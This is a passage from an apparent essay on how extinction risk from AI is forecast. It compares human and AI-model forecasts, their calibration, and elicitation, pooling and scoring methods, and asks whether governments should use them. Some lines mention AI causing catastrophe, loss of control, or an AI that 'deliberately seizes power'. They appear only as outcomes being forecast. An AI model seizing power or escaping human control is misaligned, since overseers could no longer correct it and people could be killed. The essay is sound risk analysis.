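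FRI recruited these people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how common such gaps are. But the XPT, which had recruited more widely, had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that both sides' views were roughly unchanged after four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that suits them when embarrassing feedback is far enough away. That would fit their misjudging other people's views. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence for it, since anyone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should also give a low number for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

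FRI partly checked the long-range forecasts by asking participants to predict one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower risk estimates. According to Hadshar, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. That is less than a threefold gap, compared with eightfold for the full groups. However, the top fifth of experts was only five people, and superforecasters did better at this task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

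### What the current forecasts refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now follows these risks with a panel of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and with a set of AI models, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Both use almost the same outcome as the XPT's question on AI catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, which defines the outcome as AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. AIRO's definition requires AI to be the "proximate cause" of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. People could still disagree about whether the wording covers, for example, a nuclear war that starts because a commander trusts a faulty AI warning.

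| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

LEAP's experts gave a figure for 2100 that was less than half that of the XPT experts. The two groups were made up of different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

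The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes its figures from the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The institute reports the median and repeats the exercise every week, so the figures can change. The 2050 figure was 6% at the launch, while Harford gives it as less than 5%.

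For 2050 the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, far closer together than the people in the XPT. This agreement is a poor reason to trust them, because they have learned from much of the same text and can find FRI's earlier surveys on the web. Their forecasts for different dates also imply an oddly steep rise in risk. The models gave 0.01% for the first twelve months and 0.47% for the whole period to the end of 2030, so the yearly risk would have to be about 14 times higher in the remaining three years or so than in the first. The forecasts may reflect a rapidly growing danger, or the models may, like some people, give each date a number of the size usually given for that date.

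The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s main argument for taking the models seriously is their record on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The test questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and from prediction markets. The superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so FRI had to extrapolate their performance. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline.

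Even if models do match superforecasters on the test, that is little evidence of how well they forecast catastrophes. The test can only use questions that resolve soon, and it scores forecasts with a form of the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes 0.01% from 1%. A model could match superforecasters on every such question and still be wrong about the probability of extinction by a factor of a hundred. Matching them on extinction too wouldn't show that the model was accurate, because nobody knows how accurate superforecasters are on that question.

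Several prominent researchers give figures above those in the table, but many of them are forecasting something else. Hubinger gives a chance of more than 10% that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. That outcome is far worse than the death of 10% of humanity, and the deadline is much earlier than 2100, so Hubinger and AIRO disagree by more than their percentages suggest. Harford reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. FRI describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of extinction, but Amodei told the news site Axios that it was the chance that things go really badly, which could mean many things.

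Headlines can also conflate extinction with loss of control, which people might survive. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risk answered a survey, and their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. One of them put the probability of extinction alone below 10%. Most of the attendees had chosen to work on the problem because they thought it serious, so their median was likely to be high.

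### Low forecasts that came true

Forecasters can also give numbers that are too low. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and its experts at 8.6%. FRI's accuracy report also covers AI results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages).

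| Probability given to the result that occurred | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly a result favors the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four depended mainly on how fast language models improved after 2022, so anyone who got that wrong would have missed all four. In the extreme case where that alone decided the results, the four together would provide about as much evidence as one of them, or less than 4 to 1.

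One event that happens after being given a 2.3% chance does not prove bad calibration, since about one in 43 such events should happen. The forecasters underestimated some kinds of progress, but they overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024, and the true amount was 0.01 million.

Forecasters have, however, continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on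 the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Prize Problems in September 2026. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters had given a 5% chance of AI solving one within the year, as Alexander (2026) recounts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. This matters for AIRO because models that underestimate AI progress may also underestimate its risks.

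Forecasters have indicated how much the risk should rise if AI progresses faster. In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, or 1% if AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates imply that having underestimated the speed of AI would justify multiplying the long-run figures by about three to five.

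A much larger correction would need evidence that forecasters also misjudge how very capable AI affects the world. Todd's evidence on that is mixed. Revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, but most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. No question resolved so far tests whether very capable AI would kill people on a vast scale, which was the main dispute in the adversarial collaboration. The most accurate forecasters on the XPT's 38 resolved questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

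## Proposed remedies and how far they have been tested

A good short-run record does not show whose extinction forecasts to trust, so researchers have looked for better ways to collect and combine forecasts and to reward forecasters. They have tested some of these methods on questions with known answers or early deadlines. Nobody has tested one on an event like extinction, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could.

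### Helping people find the right number

Reference values are meant to help people who have little sense of how small a tiny probability is. Karger thinks most people cannot picture a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, because few everyday events are that rare. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger asked Rodriguez, the host, to estimate the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed that it was below 1 in a million. After Karger mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill slightly more people than lightning and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so the first guess was too low by a factor of more than 20 and the second by a factor of about 1.4.

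The comparison raised this estimate, whereas FRI's list of examples had lowered the public's, so reference values can move answers in either direction. But one success wouldn't show that the method works, and this may not have been one. Rodriguez asked whether the question meant dying "ever in their life", and Karger answered in terms of deaths in a specific year. The 1 in 50,000 figure appears to be a lifetime risk, which over 80 years is about 1 in 4 million a year. If Rodriguez was thinking of a single year, the first guess was right.

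Rodriguez could also use the lightning figure because she knew something about both dangers. Hardly anyone knows enough about AI-caused extinction to say whether it is more or less likely than death by lightning. The examples can also anchor people's estimates, as seems to have happened with the respondents who picked whatever value was lowest on FRI's list.

Morris describes a variant in which researchers name a comparison value and ask people only whether the risk is higher or lower, so people never have to produce a number. The method comes from experiments on how people perceive brightness or loudness. If the answer could lie anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 billion, four such comparisons can narrow it to within a factor of about four. The first value may still act as an anchor, which researchers could check by starting different people at different values and comparing their final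 estimates.

In a comment on Morris's post, Pinsent suggested asking people first to pick a range one order of magnitude wide, such as 1% to 10% or 0.1% to 1%, and then to give a more exact figure. This requires no knowledge of lightning, but the list of ranges has to end somewhere, and some people may again pick the lowest one. Pinsent also proposed telling respondents what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% for extinction through any biological cause and 0.8% for natural pandemics is implying that 80% of the biological risk is natural, and may want to change one of the numbers. This can catch contradictions, but it would miss a person whose answers were all a thousand times too high. Pinsent gave no test results for either idea.

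Karger and colleagues propose reversing some questions, so that the researcher supplies the probability and the forecaster supplies the outcome. For example, a researcher could ask for the number of deaths that a pandemic would have only a 0.1% chance of exceeding. Forecasters would not have to write tiny probabilities, but they would still have to understand what 0.1% means. The method also needs an outcome that can be measured as an amount, so it suits pandemic deaths better than a yes-or-no question about extinction.

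### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers can compare formats by testing them on risks recorded in official statistics. Karger told Rodriguez in 2024 that Atanasov's experiment was doing this for events of low and moderate probability. Among the first few hundred participants, some formats produced more accurate answers than others for low-probability events. Karger did not say which, and warned that the result might not hold up. Neither FRI nor Atanasov appears to have published the findings.

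A test like this can mislead if it includes only rare events. Any format that lowers people's estimates will seem to work for lightning, bee stings and falling fridges, even if it doesn't help people tell one risk from another. For example, Fischhoff and MacGregor's question about survivors per death produced relatively accurate estimates for the least deadly conditions and very inaccurate ones for cancer. A fair test therefore needs some dangers that sound remote but are fairly common.

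Karger says lightning and AI are similar in that Rodriguez knew neither risk before the conversation, but lightning, unlike AI, has a base rate. To connect the two cases, Karger suggests intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Technology may have changed the risk by then, but today's figures still help. Whether a method that works for lightning also works for extinction probably depends on the kind of error it corrects. If people hold a sensible belief but misstate it when they turn it into a number, a format that prevents this for lightning may well do so for extinction. The format can't correct a mistaken belief, though it can help people state it more clearly.

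FRI also plans to use simulated worlds. If researchers run a computer model of an epidemic a million times and the disease kills most of the population in 30 runs, the probability of that outcome in the simulated world is 3 in 100,000, and researchers can score people's estimates against it. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to practise on stable systems, which tend to absorb shocks, and unstable ones, where a small change can grow quickly. Forecasting in simulated worlds is closer to forecasting extinction than answering the lightning question is, because people have to reason about how a disaster might develop instead of recalling how often it happens.

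But forecasters who disagree about AI disagree about how the world works, and a simulation's designers have already decided how its world works. Karger and colleagues also concede that a century of research has shown that it is hard to make training in one subject improve performance in another. They expect the work to be more ambitious than a US intelligence research programme on forecasting that cost tens of millions of dollars.

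### Splitting the event into parts

A forecaster can avoid estimating a tiny probability directly by breaking a disaster into steps. Suppose they give the first step a 20% chance, the second a 5% chance if the first happens, and the third a 1% chance if both do. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, although no single estimate was below 1%. Karger and colleagues recommend arranging the steps in a branching diagram, which also forces people to say how they think the disaster would happen.

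However, the estimate can depend on how many steps the argument is split into. Many people are reluctant to call any step more than 90% likely. If they give every step 90%, an argument with three steps comes out at 73%, and the same argument split into ten steps comes out at 35%. People may also estimate a later step without imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If two steps each seem 10% likely, but the first would make the second 80% likely, the chance of both is 8%, not the 1% they would get by multiplying 10% by 10%. The product also covers only one route to disaster, so the total risk is higher if there are others.

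Splitting a risk into separate causes tends to raise the estimate. Someone who gives at least 1% to anything that sounds possible will reach about 10% across ten causes, though they might have given the whole risk 2%. A forecaster can check whether splitting has distorted the estimate in either direction by redoing it with fewer parts, or by estimating the chance that things go well. If the answers differ a lot, much of the result comes from how the problem was split.

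Steps that resolve soon would also show who is right. FRI looked for such questions in its 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI. Karger told Rodriguez that the best question resolving by 2030 could be expected to narrow the gap between the two groups, which was roughly 25 percentage points, by only about one point.

Another way to divide the problem is by severity. AIRO's questions cover AI-caused losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity, and Harford notes that people can observe the smaller losses and perhaps learn from them about the larger ones. Vasco Grilo, another commenter under Morris's post, wanted more levels between the death of 10% of humanity and the XPT's definition of extinction. Grilo suspected that many forecasters were imagining the death of 99% to 99.99% of people when they forecast extinction. Even 99.99% would leave 800,000 alive, which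 is 160 times the XPT's threshold of 5,000.

This approach works well for asteroids. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) explains that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. It is much less clear that small AI accidents and human extinction follow a single relation of this kind. An AI system that loses a company a billion pounds through a software error may have little in common with one that deliberately seizes power. A run of small accidents might also lead to precautions that prevent a large one.

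### Combining the answers

Pooling forecasts is the best-tested remedy on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the XPT's short-run forecasts beat individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. But with very small probabilities, the choice of pooling method can affect the result more than the forecasts themselves do. The table shows three averages of the same five forecasts, and how each average changes when one forecast does.

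| Five forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The same, with 50% in place of 10% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| The same, with 0% in place of 0.001% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five forecasters is right but has no idea which. In practice, it is only slightly more than the highest forecast divided by five. If the forecasts are for extinction, the mean implies about 180 million expected deaths, compared with 8 million for each of the other two averages.

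The median depends only on the order of the answers, so a minority of wild answers cannot move it far, but neither can a minority who know something the others don't. The geometric mean assumes that people are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the number chosen. With 1 in 100,000 the geometric mean is 0.1%, and with 1 in 10 billion it is 0.01%.

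Averaging forecasts cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Narayanan and Kapoor object that most forecasters of AI risk may share the same biases, in which case adding forecasters would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

A reward paid in 2100 for an accurate forecast will motivate few people today. Under reciprocal scoring, researchers divide accurate forecasters into teams and can reward each team within days for predicting the other's median forecast. If the teams cannot communicate, and the truth is the best clue each has to the other's answer, each does best by trying to work out the truth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the rules have to prevent collusion and lazy guessing, since two teams that both answered 50% without thinking would get perfect scores.

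Karger described to Rodriguez a test in which 1,500 members of the public, in three equal groups, answered questions that would resolve soon. One group had no reward for accuracy, one earned money for predicting the outcomes, and one had to predict what superforecasters would say. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but trying harder helps only if there is useful information to find, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is any about AI extinction. They add that forecasters in a future tournament could simply take the XPT's published medians and adjust them slightly.

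The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk for every source of catastrophe and extinction, not only AI. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth of predictors put it at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the estimates were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a reason to prefer the lower forecasts, since people who can predict what others will say have probably understood their arguments.

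But the pattern could arise even if the high forecasts were right, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the typical forecaster says 1%. Someone who believes 30% and expects others to say 15% will miss by 14 percentage points, while someone who believes 1 in a million and expects everyone to agree will miss by about one point. If the score uses percentage points, people with low estimates will do well whatever the true risk is. Karger and colleagues also warn that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

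Clancy has another argument that doesn't depend on reciprocal scoring. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. AI seems unlikely to affect the risk of natural catastrophes, so at least one group seems to be generally too pessimistic or too optimistic. Clancy thinks excessive pessimism is more likely, because pessimists have a reason to become experts on catastrophe, whereas optimists have no special reason to become superforecasters.

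### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should leave AI extinction probabilities out of policy altogether. Their premise is that a democratic government must be able to justify restrictions to those harmed by them, such as companies that would lose access to openly released AI models. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of accuracy, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

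Forecasters use past events such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which reveal little about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some researchers use theory, estimating when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but this doesn't address whether people will lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no event has perfect precedents and that AI risk differs from other forecasting problems only in degree. Still, the adversarial collaboration supports their argument, because its two sides chose different precedents and could not agree on which were better.

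To show that a record of accuracy doesn't help either, they imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that it never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier rule.

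These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores more than the difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. About 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. About 5 of these events would happen, but the cautious forecaster would predict 10. A tournament that asked only about such unlikely events would therefore need roughly 1,000 questions, which is feasible, at least for AI forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they call this kind of overestimation undetectable. They are right that no such tournament could include human extinction, and success at forecasting other kinds of unlikely events might not carry over to it.

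They also argue that the forecasts are probably too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both points are plausible. Their claim that the logarithmic rule encourages unsure forecasters to give the top of their range is weaker. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in a million should report about 0.5%, because that is their overall probability. They leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low because, in their view, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

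Karger replies, in the interview with Rodriguez, that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and a commenter under their essay asked whether those policies shouldn't also work if the risk were high.

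Clancy's study of science funding shows how much a policy can depend on an estimate of extinction risk that usually goes unstated. Faster science makes people richer and healthier but may also bring engineered pandemics sooner. Under the experts' forecasts of extinction, speeding up science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of present-day welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is about 20,000 to 100,000 years. Anyone who funds science takes a position on this trade-off, knowingly or not. But a sceptic can fairly object that a calculation is a poor basis for policy when its result depends so heavily on whose forecasts it uses.

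Karger suggests that people who use such forecasts in models should add the error from elicitation to the stated uncertainty. This can raise or lower the average estimate, depending on the direction of the error. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%. If the right figure is equally likely to be 0.038%, 0.38% or 3.8%, the average is 1.4%, nearly four times the original. If people only overstate the risk, and the right figure is equally likely to be 0.38%, 0.038% or 0.0038%, the average is 0.14%. Some choices are less sensitive to such errors. When a government compares two policies against the same danger, an error that multiplies every estimate by ten does not change which policy is better, although it may change whether either is worth the money.

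Morris reports a precautionary proposal to treat small risks that forecasters cannot tell apart as if they were all as large as the largest. Treating a 0.000001% chance of human extinction as 0.001% raises the expected deaths from 80 to 80,000. If Pinsent is right that forecasters mostly overestimate these risks, the rule inflates numbers that are already too high. The experiments on causes of death support Pinsent for rare dangers in general, but Fischhoff and MacGregor's results show that a different format can reverse the error. Pinsent added that a few people who underestimate the risks would not matter if researchers use the median, which is true as long as those people remain a minority.

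The rule also gives no guidance when acting and not acting both carry tiny risks. Banning a technology might prevent one catastrophe and leave humanity defenceless against another, and if nobody can tell how small either risk is, the rule rounds both up to the same figure. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, present the dispute as a choice between kinds of error. Superforecasters try to catch real threats with few false alarms, while their critics accept many false alarms to avoid missing a threat to the whole system. Karger and colleagues point out that protecting institutions against every extreme event would be extremely expensive. Deciding which threats come first requires at least a rough idea of their probabilities.
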